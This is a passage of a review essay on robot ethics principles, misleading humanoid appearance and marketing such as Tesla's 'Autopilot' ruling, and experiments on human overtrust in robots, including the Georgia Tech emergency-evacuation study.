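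Woods admitted that the law on self-protection is the most complicated. In his example, a robot near a ledge should normally refuse to drive off it, but if a person needs it to, control has to pass smoothly to that person. Sometimes the machine should keep control because a human would react too slowly, as when software overrides a pilot who is about to exceed the aircraft's safe limits. Awkward transfers of control have contributed to failures in other automated systems, so Murphy and Woods consider it unethical for designers to ignore the research on them. A robot with more autonomy therefore also needs to be better at working with people.

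### The UK principles and the rule against deception

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC) and one for the arts and humanities, brought together a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group wrote five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. They went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published them formally. In short:

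1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. As far as practicable, they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and the process of designing them should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".
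5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group wrote rules although nobody had asked for them. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the organisers wanted a discussion and the academics wanted something to show for their time. The government feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. But the participants had all seen people become badly confused about what robots are, and they worried that companies and governments could exploit this, for example by setting up a robot to take the blame for its makers.

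The rule against deception was the hardest to phrase, and the group's two versions of it differ slightly. The version for the general public forbids using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. The semi-legal version also requires transparency, which would apply even to a robot that exploits nobody. Boden and colleagues were thinking of a toy companion whose manufacturer waits until the owner is attached to it, then claims the toy has needs that cost money. They accept that it is sometimes desirable for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who deals with it can find out what it really is. They suggest a visible bar code, or a register that lists what the robot can do.

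Some roboticists object that a companion robot has to deceive people to work, because a lonely person feels better only if the robot seems to care. Bryson replies that this is a question for experiment and doubts that it is true, since people get deeply involved with fictional characters. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (2016) also maintains that a robot can be openly a machine and still engage people's emotions, but it offers a research programme rather than a finished demonstration. The comparison with fiction is weakest for people with dementia, who are among the vulnerable users the rule is supposed to protect and may be unable to keep in mind that the companion is a machine. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, makes a more fundamental criticism, asking whether the rule is correct about the nature of robots.

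The rule's main limitation for overtrust is that it covers what a robot is more clearly than what it can do. Bryson says that the participants also wanted users not to be deceived about robots' capacities, but the text mentions only their machine nature. Someone can know that a humanoid is a machine and still believe that it will catch them if they fall. Andra Keay, who runs the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, comes closer to addressing the problem in Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023). Her five laws follow the British ones, but she interprets the rule about products to mean that robots should "do what they claim to do".

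### Where the proposals conflict

Hedlund and Persson summarise a 2017 proposal by the American legal scholar Jack Balkin for businesses that operate robots, AI agents and algorithms. These businesses would have to be trustworthy towards their users and the general public, and they could not shift the burdens of automated decisions onto others. For example, if a delivery company saved money on couriers but pedestrians had to step into the road to get round its robots, Balkin's duties would give those pedestrians a complaint against the company, even if they had never bought anything from it.

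Frank Pasquale proposed adding a rule to Balkin's that would oblige a robot's creator to limit how its code can evolve. He had in mind Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that quickly picked up racist and misogynist messages. *The New Laws of Robotics*, an extract from Pasquale's 2020 book, sets out four laws. Robots and AI should complement professionals instead of replacing them, should not "counterfeit humanity", should not intensify arms races, and must always indicate who created, controls and owns them.

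| | Murphy and Woods | UK principles | Pasquale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | Robots may use human social signals | Allowed if people can find out what the robot is and it does not exploit the vulnerable | Robots should not "counterfeit humanity" |
| Weapons | No specific law | Only for national security | No arms races, including between states |
| Replacing workers | No specific law | No specific rule | Robots should complement professionals |
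| Tracing responsibility | An event recorder shows what happened | People can find the legally responsible person | The robot indicates its creator, controller and owner |

The principles conflict most over whether robots should imitate people. Murphy and Woods ask whether a robot in a hospital corridor should acknowledge the people it passes by saying "excuse me" or nodding its camera, and they see research on robots that express emotion as useful. Pasquale sees little to gain and much to lose from putting software into humanoid bodies in hospitals, schools, police stations or even factories. The British group falls in between, since a humanoid nurse with a warm voice could satisfy its rule by wearing a clear label but would still break Pasquale's.

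Some of this disagreement could disappear in practice, because a cart can signal politely with a chime and a light, which help passersby without suggesting a person. But a natural human voice is easier to understand than a chime, and Keay considers such a voice potentially deceptive if it sounds as though a real person is listening and speaking. A designer who wants people to understand the robot quickly will therefore be tempted to make it more humanlike than Pasquale would accept.

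Pasquale also disagrees with Murphy and Woods about who is responsible when a robot is hacked. Pasquale would hold a hacker responsible for the robot's wrongdoing once the hacker has disabled the constraints its creator built in. Murphy and Woods make security one of the developer's duties, so a developer who left the robot easy to break into would presumably share the blame. The British principles allow designer and user to share fault when a design problem and a user's modification both contribute, and a similar rule would be sensible for hacking.

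Murphy and Woods want robots to protect themselves by avoiding stairs and collisions. The British group deleted a phrase that would have let owners build in "self-defence", because it did not want robots to carry tasers against thieves and vandals. These positions are compatible, but Asimov's phrase about a robot protecting its own existence could cover both avoiding stairs and carrying tasers. Bryson similarly argues that lethal robots have no place in policing, because an officer may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend.

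Pasquale's rule about jobs has no counterpart in the British principles or Murphy and Woods's laws, and it is hard to apply. He would let machines take over dangerous or degrading work if the current workers receive fair pay and help moving to other roles, and would protect work that is, or ought to be, fulfilling. Many drivers would say their job fits neither description. Pasquale asks whether Asimov's laws would allow governments to slow the adoption of driverless cars because of the harm to drivers, but his own rule does not clearly answer that question either.

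### China's guidelines and proposed standards

China has recently begun to turn similar principles into detailed requirements. On 30 November 2026 its science ministry issued non-binding ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots, written by a national subcommittee on AI ethics. In a report for the *People's Daily*, *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, Gu (谷, 2026) describes them as a reference for research bodies and researchers.

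China's guidelines are more specific than the Western lists. Robots should carry an easily recognised marker, and must not hide that they aren't human or imitate human identity so that people mistake them for humans, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). This is closer to the British position than to Pasquale's because a robot may look human as long as nobody is likely to be fooled. Developers should also provide ways for a person to take control and to suspend, adjust or end what the robot is doing.

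In Xinhua's fuller Chinese account, *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, Wen (温, 2026) reports that robots for children, old people and disabled people need a separate risk assessment. Developers of companion robots should assess how hard it will be for users to give the robot up, and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot to prolong use or strengthen attachment. These requirements address the problem of the British group's toy companion earlier, before the owner becomes attached and the manufacturer can exploit that attachment. For robots that keep learning, developers should specify which decisions the robot may make alone and which a person must confirm, so that people can still supervise its behaviour.

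The guidelines also address two problems that many short lists of principles miss. According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, a report in *Science and Technology Daily*, developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major update, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting. Otherwise, a robot that was safe carrying goods in a warehouse might enter a nursing home based on its old assessment. Liu also reports that the guidelines call for accurate evaluation of research results, without one-sided exaggeration, so that the public can understand robots realistically. Few other provisions in these documents directly address overtrust.

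Two days later the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. Unlike ISO's standards, a mandatory national standard binds manufacturers in China. The ministry's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), lists projects that still need approval and invites comments on them from 3 to 9 December 2026. Drafting would start after approval, so none of the nine standards binds anyone yet. They are separate from the technical standards for humanoids that China has already approved.

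The proposed ethics standard is the closest to the principles in this section. Zhou and Zhang (周 and 张, 2026) describe its planned contents in a Xinhua report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. A humanoid would have to indicate that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. It could not induce users to become emotionally dependent on it. It would need a one-touch control to turn off its emotional mode, and the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would have to carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter. The standard would also require consent for data collection, encryption of biometric data and permanent destruction of the data when the owner scraps the robot.

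The identifier would put the fifth British principle into practice, since it is meant to make any ethics incident traceable to whoever is responsible (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The other eight standards cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. The data recording standard might eventually require something like Murphy and Woods's black box. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what is feasible, but they also benefit from requirements that their current products already meet.

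Requiring constant disclosure goes further than the British rule, which requires only that people be able to find out that a robot is a machine. Its usefulness will depend on details the drafters have not yet written. A small light might satisfy the requirement but mean nothing to a confused patient, and a spoken reminder every few minutes would annoy most households. Few people will mistake today's humanoids for humans. People are more likely to misjudge what these robots can do, and a reminder that they are robots does not correct that.

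### Whether principles change anything without enforcement

Keay has surveyed most of the published guides and principles for robots, and considers most of them "ethical hand wringing" that achieves nothing, because they ignore who would be responsible and how anyone would make progress towards the goals. Bryson, who helped write one of the sets Keay likes, is sympathetic to part of this criticism. She notes that people generally regard unenforceable laws as useless or even harmful, and says she would love to see the British principles become law but has not discovered how.

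Some principles have not lasted. In 2007, South Korea planned a Robot Ethics Charter that would reflect Asimov's laws, but Hedlund and Persson note that the 2018 revision does not mention those laws. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, argues that the British principles also failed to last, because the workshop that wrote them started from an inadequate idea of what it means to be human.

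The history of the British principles gives some reason to disagree with Szollosy. They became part of BS 8611, a 2016 British Standard on the ethical design of robots. The standard is voluntary, but a company can put it in a contract more easily than a list from a workshop. Bryson, defending her own work, also claims that the AI principles the G20 and OECD countries adopted in 2019 are the same five in a slightly different order. This somewhat overstates the similarity, since a principle about human wellbeing replaced the rule about weapons.

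The British group recommended registering whoever is responsible for a robot, much as governments already do for cars. By 2016 some countries had introduced mandatory licensing for drones. Bryson correctly presents this as a prediction that came true, but it is weak evidence that the principle caused the change. Drones were a visible nuisance, and governments would probably have thought of registration by themselves, though the principle may have helped by offering a workable solution in advance.

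Keay proposes a robot registry with licence plates, published tests of the algorithms, independent ethics boards, and ombudspeople to deal with the public, officials and industry. She also favours awards for good robots, because an association can start giving them immediately, while a standard takes years. Awards may help careful companies sell their robots, but they are unlikely to stop other companies from being careless.

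The objection is right about principles that never become binding, but some later do, and the Chinese proposals suggest that the easiest to convert are those that are easy to check. An inspector can check an identifier, a switch or a marker in a few minutes. Checking that a robot does not induce emotional dependence would require access to the company's training goals or a long study of its users. The request not to exaggerate what robots can do would be even harder to enforce, and the reported contents of the ethics standard include nothing like it.

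## A robot's appearance as a promise about its abilities

Brooks's first law, on the promise of appearance, is based on the claim that people judge a robot's abilities by its shape, so they expect human abilities from a robot with a human shape. A customer who pays for those abilities and doesn't get them won't buy again or recommend the robot, so the designer should not make it look more capable than it is.

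Brooks illustrates the law with two iRobot products. The Roomba is low enough to clean under the overhang of kitchen cabinets, and round so that it can turn on the spot without hitting anything else. Its handle correctly suggests that a person can pick it up, and nothing about it suggests that it could clean windows. The PackBot, a remotely operated military robot, runs on tracks like a miniature tank and looks able to cross rough ground. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, operators drove PackBots up rubble-covered staircases, opened doors with them and pointed their cameras at pressure and temperature gauges.

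In both machines, the parts that suggest an ability also provide it. Tracks, for example, look good for climbing because they are. A humanoid's hands suggest that it can do everything people do with their hands, but most of that depends on touch sensors and software that a buyer cannot see. A face suggests that a robot can see and converse. *Three Laws of Robot Design* attributes to Brooks the remark that a robot with eyes "had better be able to see". According to *Humanoid Factors* (2026), an adult-sized humanoid invites people to expect adult competence, while a small, childlike one may seem less able but easier to approach.

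Humanoids at work in late 2025 did far less than their shape suggests. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* includes the examples of Agility Robotics' Digit, which carries warehouse totes, and Figure AI's robots, which work on assembly lines. Brooks wrote that September that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in March that the problem would be solved within a few years. Brooks accepts that a humanoid's looks can help a company raise money, and they might persuade an investor who shares Huang's view, but a customer needs a robot that works now.

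### From one task to another

Brooks's first law of artificial intelligence concerns a similar mistake. People who see a machine perform one task assume it has the general competence of a person who could do that task.

When a person does one chore well, we can usually infer that they can do similar ones, because the chores require many of the same abilities. Someone who loads a dishwasher has to recognise a glass, judge how hard to grip it and notice a toddler reaching for a knife, and these abilities are also useful for clearing a table. But an engineer can build a machine that loads dishwashers without most of them, for example by always putting the dishes and the rack in the same place. That machine's success is almost no evidence that it could clear a table. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls inferring broad ability from success at one task a fallacy of composition.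 One of its examples is a system that detects pneumonia on chest scans. People may assume the system is good at diagnosis in general, though it might fail on rarer diseases or on scans from a different group of patients.

Inferring broader ability from one success is less wrong for a robot that runs on a general model than for a single-purpose machine, because the first robot uses the same vision and language abilities for many tasks. But an observer may struggle to tell which kind of robot they are watching, since the two may look identical while they fold the same shirt.

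People limit how far they generalise. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), 32 people watched a real one-armed robot either pick up objects or find its way around a room, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it with other tasks. Afterwards, their trust in a task of the same type differed by an average of only 0.28 points from their trust in the task they had watched, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. The demonstrations still changed trust in the other type of task a little. These results fit Brooks's claim that people generalise to areas that "seem related", but they don't show that people's estimates are inflated, because the researchers didn't compare trust with what the robot could do.

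Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, come closer to testing inflation, though with chatbots. They showed people a language model's answer to one question, asked how well it would do on another, and collected almost 19,000 such judgements. For most random pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's expectations about the second. When it did, people could end up getting more wrong answers from a more capable model. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might rightly trust A with arithmetic alone and wrongly trust B with all three subjects. If the user asks B equally many questions on each, B gets a third of them wrong, while A, asked only arithmetic, gets none wrong. Vafa and colleagues estimated that something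 like this happens when mistakes have serious consequences, because short interactions made people overconfident about the largest models.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people assume a machine's abilities are more closely linked than a person's, which goes further than Brooks's view that people err by treating a machine like a person. The study's 203 participants answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and guessed the scores of another player, either a person or an AI system of similar accuracy. Participants without feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and the person by only 0.8. Participants who saw the real scores still expected the AI's results in different subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's would, although the actual patterns were similar.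 Fiction may contribute to this assumption, since *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that exposure to fictional robots raises people's expectations of real ones.

### Experiments on humanlike form

Evidence is mixed on whether a human shape makes people expect more ability from a robot. A recent review, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, concludes that people generally attribute more human qualities, including intelligence, to more humanlike robots. But several experiments that measured competence or intelligence separately found small effects or none.

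Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three robots. Toyota's HSR is a plain machine with one arm, Nao is a small humanoid, and Nadine looks almost like a real woman. Each person described the robot in three words, then wrote the explanations they expected it to give for doing household chores. Kopecka and Such counted how many of these explanations implied that the robot had a mind, for instance by mentioning what it knew or wanted.

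| | HSR | Nao | Nadine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score, out of 100 | 9.85 | 45.92 | 96.95 |
| Explanations that imply a mind | 64% | 72% | 74% |
| Words meaning "intelligent", out of 180 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Words meaning "autonomous", out of 180 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Words meaning "useful", out of 180 | 29 | 19 | 20 |
| Words meaning "eerie", out of 180 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Human likeness correlated only weakly with explanations that imply a mind (0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Its correlation with "intelligent" and "autonomous" was practically zero. People called the least humanlike robot useful most often, though that difference could be due to chance. These results count against a simple version of Brooks's law, but not decisively, because Kopecka and Such told all participants that the robot was an autonomous household helper and had already done the chores. Participants therefore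 had little need to guess its abilities from its looks.

A physical body also made little difference to perceived competence in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), which compared a robot with a tablet and a smart speaker. The researchers had expected the robot to seem the most competent. Participants gave it an average competence rating of 5.40, compared with 5.24 for the tablet and 5.68 for the speaker, and the only reliable difference was between the speaker and the tablet. Device type explained about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain.

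Some older experiments did find an effect. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021), people rated a robot with a humanlike face at 5.65 for competence and one with a mechanical face at 4.68. An ambiguous face between the two scored lowest, at 4.37, so making a face slightly more human does not necessarily make the robot seem more competent. Participants in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* thought Nao was more useful than the less humanlike PeopleBot. They also thought it was more durable, which has little to do with looking human and suggests that they liked it better overall.

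Voice has had less attention. The survey in *One Size Does not Fit All* (2023) found that people want a social robot's voice to be more humanlike than its appearance, but this finding doesn't show what they think a robot with such a voice can do.

A robot's humanlike look may affect people's trust in it more than their estimates of its ability. *Calm beats cute*, an experiment with companion robots that simulate breathing, found that the more humanlike a robot seemed to people, the more trustworthy they rated it (standardised coefficient 0.58). The link with competence ratings was much weaker (0.14). The same people gave all the ratings, so a good overall impression could have raised several of them at once. If the difference is real, it matters for safety, because people may rely on a humanlike robot without having decided that it is especially capable.

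People seem to pay close attention to the parts of a robot's body that a task requires. In *Bot Appétit!*, Ringe, Thiele and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to set up a virtual kitchen for cooking with a robot, using eleven robots across the study. They told participants to assume the robot could carry out every step of the recipe, but participants still withheld tasks from robots that looked too small, or whose grippers looked too stiff to shape dough. Participants gave plenty of work to Stretch, PR2 and Baxter, but few wanted to share a task with them. They preferred to work alongside the humanoid Pepper or the doglike Spot. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but the results support Brooks's account of the Roomba and the PackBot, in which people look at tracks and handles, better than the idea that a human outline alone suggests ability.

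### Videos and hidden operators

Most people have never encountered a humanoid robot, so their expectations come largely from videos. Some data now support Brooks's complaints that these videos may be sped up, show remotely controlled robots or be the best of many takes. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, tested 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Each watched 12 videos, some computer-generated. Roughly half the participants saw text with each video that disclosed any computer-generated imagery or teleoperation and pointed out the visible signs of it.

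Without the text, people judged correctly whether a robot was teleoperated 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. They often suspected an operator when there wasn't one, so gullibility alone doesn't explain their errors. They recognised 64.7% of the teleoperated videos but only 44.6% of the others. They were worse at spotting computer-generated videos, identifying just 36.5% of them.

Nakajima also asked people what the robots could do. In 43.5% of answers, people overestimated the settings in which a robot could perform the task, for example by choosing real-world conditions for a robot that worked only in a laboratory. In 35.0%, they overestimated its range of tasks. Another 27.9% got the range right, so the remaining 37% or so presumably underestimated it. Overestimation and underestimation are both common, so "wildly overinflated" is too sweeping a description of the public's expectations.

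The disclosures reduced overestimates of the setting by only 1.6 percentage points and of the range of tasks by 1.1, less than a twentieth of the overestimate in each case. The improvement was no longer detectable when participants then watched videos without the text. Nakajima concludes that the field should make disclosure standard, with a permanent tag in the corner of the picture. This would take almost no effort and seems worth doing, but the small effect suggests that hidden teleoperation is not the main reason people overestimate robots. A tag reading "autonomous" also leaves out how many attempts failed and whether the robot could do the task in another room, information that might correct more of the error.

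At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in 2025, robots played football and boxed. In a person, these would be signs of strength, balance and quick reactions useful for almost any physical job, so the events can mislead even a live audience about what else the robots can do. Scientific American reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson was disappointed, because people really want a robot that does chores. He proposed alternative events in which a robot would have to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out, pick up after a dog with a bag, or wipe peanut butter from its own hand. A child who can box can learn these tasks in an afternoon, but for a robot they are harder than boxing because they depend on touch and on handling soft or sticky things, which a football match doesn't test.

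The same confusion can continue after deployment. Brooks wrote in 2024 that remote staff, unseen by passengers, were helping San Francisco's driverless cars out of trouble every couple of minutes. He also describes a chain of shops without checkouts where cameras appeared to work out what each customer had taken. Remote workers actually spent an hour or more per customer watching the recordings. Remote help is a sensible way to run an unfinished system, but customers who don't know about it will credit the machine with the workers' judgement.

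### The name "Autopilot"

A product's name can also be a promise about its abilities, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has ruled against Tesla over such a promise. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Its website said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then and still could not in December 2025, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV says its formal accusations against the company date from November 2023. Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot".

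An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found both original names misleading. "Autopilot" is at least ambiguous, since an aircraft's autopilot works with a pilot in the cockpit, but a car buyer may take the name to mean that the car drives itself. The judge did not accept ambiguity as a defence and, in a ruling quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), placed the name in a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers.

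The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend either licence.

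Tesla has also sued to overturn the decision and regain the right to use both names. It argues that the ruling baselessly portrays it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla's lawyers also say the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026, so the decision stands and the names remain out of Tesla's advertising in California.

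The complaint about witnesses has merit, because the case did not establish how many buyers had misunderstood the name. It also shows why a regulator can act on a misleading name more easily than customers can. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The customers had not proved that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). They have asked the full court to reconsider.

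### Buildings and tools made for human bodies

Makers of humanoids can reply that they chose the human shape for practical reasons, as the PackBot's makers chose tracks, and not as a sales trick. Stairs, door handles, shelves and screwdrivers all fit human bodies, so a machine with legs and hands could in principle work anywhere a person can, without anyone rebuilding the place.

The argument is strongest for a robot that must use many human tools in many places, and much weaker for one with a narrower job. The PackBot climbed stairs and opened doors at Fukushima without looking human, and a robot in a warehouse with a flat floor has little need for legs. Even where legs and hands are useful, the argument does not justify a face, since a robot can open a door or use a screwdriver without one. A company could keep the limbs and make the head a plain camera mount, which would remove some of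 the promise without reducing what the robot can do.

Hands are a harder case because they are both useful and misleading. A five-fingered hand may be the right long-term design, yet for years it will look more dexterous than it is. A Roomba's shape will never be right for stairs, but better software may bring a humanoid's abilities closer to what its shape suggests. Until that happens, the maker has to correct the impression in other ways, such as listing the tasks the robot can do or starting the first week of use with the simple ones. *Humanoid Factors* suggests that experience can help, because people's expectations move towards what they repeatedly see a robot do.

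### People who are not yet disappointed

Brooks's law predicts that customers will reject a robot that looks more capable than it is. This is plausible as a prediction about sales, but customers are disappointed only after somebody has seen the robot fail. Until then, buyers believe the robot is as capable as it looks and may leave it alone with a frail parent or a pan of hot oil. Someone may be injured the first time the robot fails, before the maker loses sales.

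Better robots can make this period longer. Suppose a household robot does 20 tasks a day. If it fails at one in ten, its owner sees about two failures a day and soon learns to watch it. If it fails at one in a thousand, the owner sees a failure about every 50 days, and weeks of good experience support a belief that may be false for the next, slightly different task. In Kelly and colleagues' study, participants still misjudged the AI's strengths and weaknesses after 16 rounds of exact scores, and a robot's owner rarely gets feedback that clear.

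The market also poorly protects people who never buy the robot. A visitor who assumes that a humanoid has seen her because its face is turned towards her cannot punish the maker by buying from another company. Nakajima doubts that reputation restrains even the companies that make misleading videos, since an impressive video attracts investment and recruits immediately, while the damage to the company's reputation is uncertain. A safety rule about appearance would therefore have to apply before the sale, as the DMV's ruling on Tesla's advertising does, and cover what bystanders are likely to believe as well as what customers will tolerate.

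## Overtrust: what it is, what experiments found and what reduces it

Overtrust means relying on a robot because of a false belief about what it can do, for example by following it through smoke. The false belief alone is not overtrust, and it is dangerous only when someone acts on it.

Researchers have defined overtrust in several ways. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of chatbot users, defines it as relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Xu quotes a definition written for robots, which includes accepting a risk because one wrongly believes the robot can perform a function. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues complained that the field had no shared framework for the problem. As a result, experiments on "overtrust" may measure what people believe, say or do, and these often differ.

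### Reliance and ability

Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. In their account, calibrated trust follows the machine's performance from task to task and over time.

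Suppose a nurse can send a hospital cart off alone or walk with it. Walking with it takes two minutes and prevents any failure, and a failed delivery costs 20 minutes. If the cart succeeds alone with probability *p*, sending it alone costs (1 − *p*) × 20 minutes on average. This is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × 20 < 2, which gives *p* > 90%.

The table compares the cart's success with the nurse's reliance on it in three places, using invented figures.

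| Place | Deliveries the cart can complete alone | Deliveries the nurse leaves to the cart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 99% | 99% | High trust, and warranted |
| Crowded corridor | 60% | 95% | Overtrust, or misuse |
| New lift | 97% | 62% | Undertrust, or disuse |

The nurse should always send the cart alone through the empty corridor and the new lift, and never through the crowded corridor. If the cart makes the same number of trips through each place, both columns average about 85%. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the nurse is perfectly calibrated, although she makes serious mistakes in two of the three places.

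The threshold also depends on what the cart carries. If it is taking blood to an emergency, and a failure is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, it should go alone only if it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Sending it through the empty corridor would then be overtrust too. People can therefore overtrust a robot by underestimating either how likely it is to fail or how much damage a failure would do.

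### Liking, curiosity and obedience

People may praise or follow a robot for reasons other than its ability. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search an outdoor area with a robotic dog for cubes that held the key to a code. A hidden operator made the dog search either well or badly, and either ignore the student or follow closely and do a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube. Students with an attentive dog that searched badly reported about as much trust in its ability as students whose dog searched well. When the dog was inattentive, bad searching reduced trust substantially.

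The questions were about the dog's competence, so its friendliness seems to have improved the students' opinion of how well it searched, not just how much they liked it. However, they only had to state their trust, and might have reported less if they had stood to lose something by answering wrongly.

Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, offered 106 people online a one-dollar bonus for getting out of a virtual maze quickly, with or without a robot guide. Sixty had a guide that took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit. For a second maze, 42 of the 60 chose the robot again, but 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it. Twelve of the 20 said they chose it out of curiosity. Counting all 42 as trusting the robot would have nearly doubled the apparent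 trust.

Participants who bet on a robot out of curiosity can lose money. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched a robot try to put a water bottle in a bin and chose whether to bet on it. Each lost bet on the robot took $2 from their payout. Researchers can compare these bets with the robot's real success rate, which is harder to do with a trust rating from 1 to 5.

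Obedience is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Volunteers may follow a robot because the experimenter introduced it and they assume that following it is part of the study. They may have no belief about the robot's ability, and might follow an arrow on the floor just as readily.

### The Georgia Tech fire experiment

The best-known experiment on overtrust is by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure:

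1. A volunteer, usually a student, followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher was steering it.
2. In the poor-guidance version, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.
3. In the conference room, with the door closed, the volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article.
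4. The researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.
5. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway through which the volunteer had come in.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot. Half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier, and the researchers had expected those people to ignore it.

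Thirteen people is a small sample. Even if only 79% of people would follow such a robot, all 13 people in a group this size would follow it about one time in twenty. Still, the result is far from what the researchers expected.

It is less clear whether the main experiment shows overtrust. Gizmodo Australia pointed out that following the robot was not such a bad lapse, since people may have thought someone had programmed it to choose the best exit. The back exit was also real. The experiment mostly shows that the robot's recent failure made no visible difference to what people did.

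The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-up studies. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but some still followed it when the alarm sounded. In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and furniture blocked the way in. Most people in that version did not leave the way they had come, and two squeezed past the furniture. Across all the versions, 95% of participants followed the robot or stayed beside it. The dark-room version is better evidence of overtrust than the main experiment because the robot's advice was plainly bad, but very few people were tested in it.

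The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) quotes the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". No robot works perfectly, so in practice designers have to choose the second option. That requires the robot to detect its own failure, and a lost robot may not detect that it is lost.

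### Why people followed the robot

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot, with its official label, lights and confident gesture, became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. Most of the volunteers said afterwards that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. These beliefs about the robot's knowledge and its makers' intentions fit a diagnosis of overtrust, but people may invent such reasons afterwards. Wagner reports in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that evacuees' recorded movements often conflict with their own accounts of what they did.

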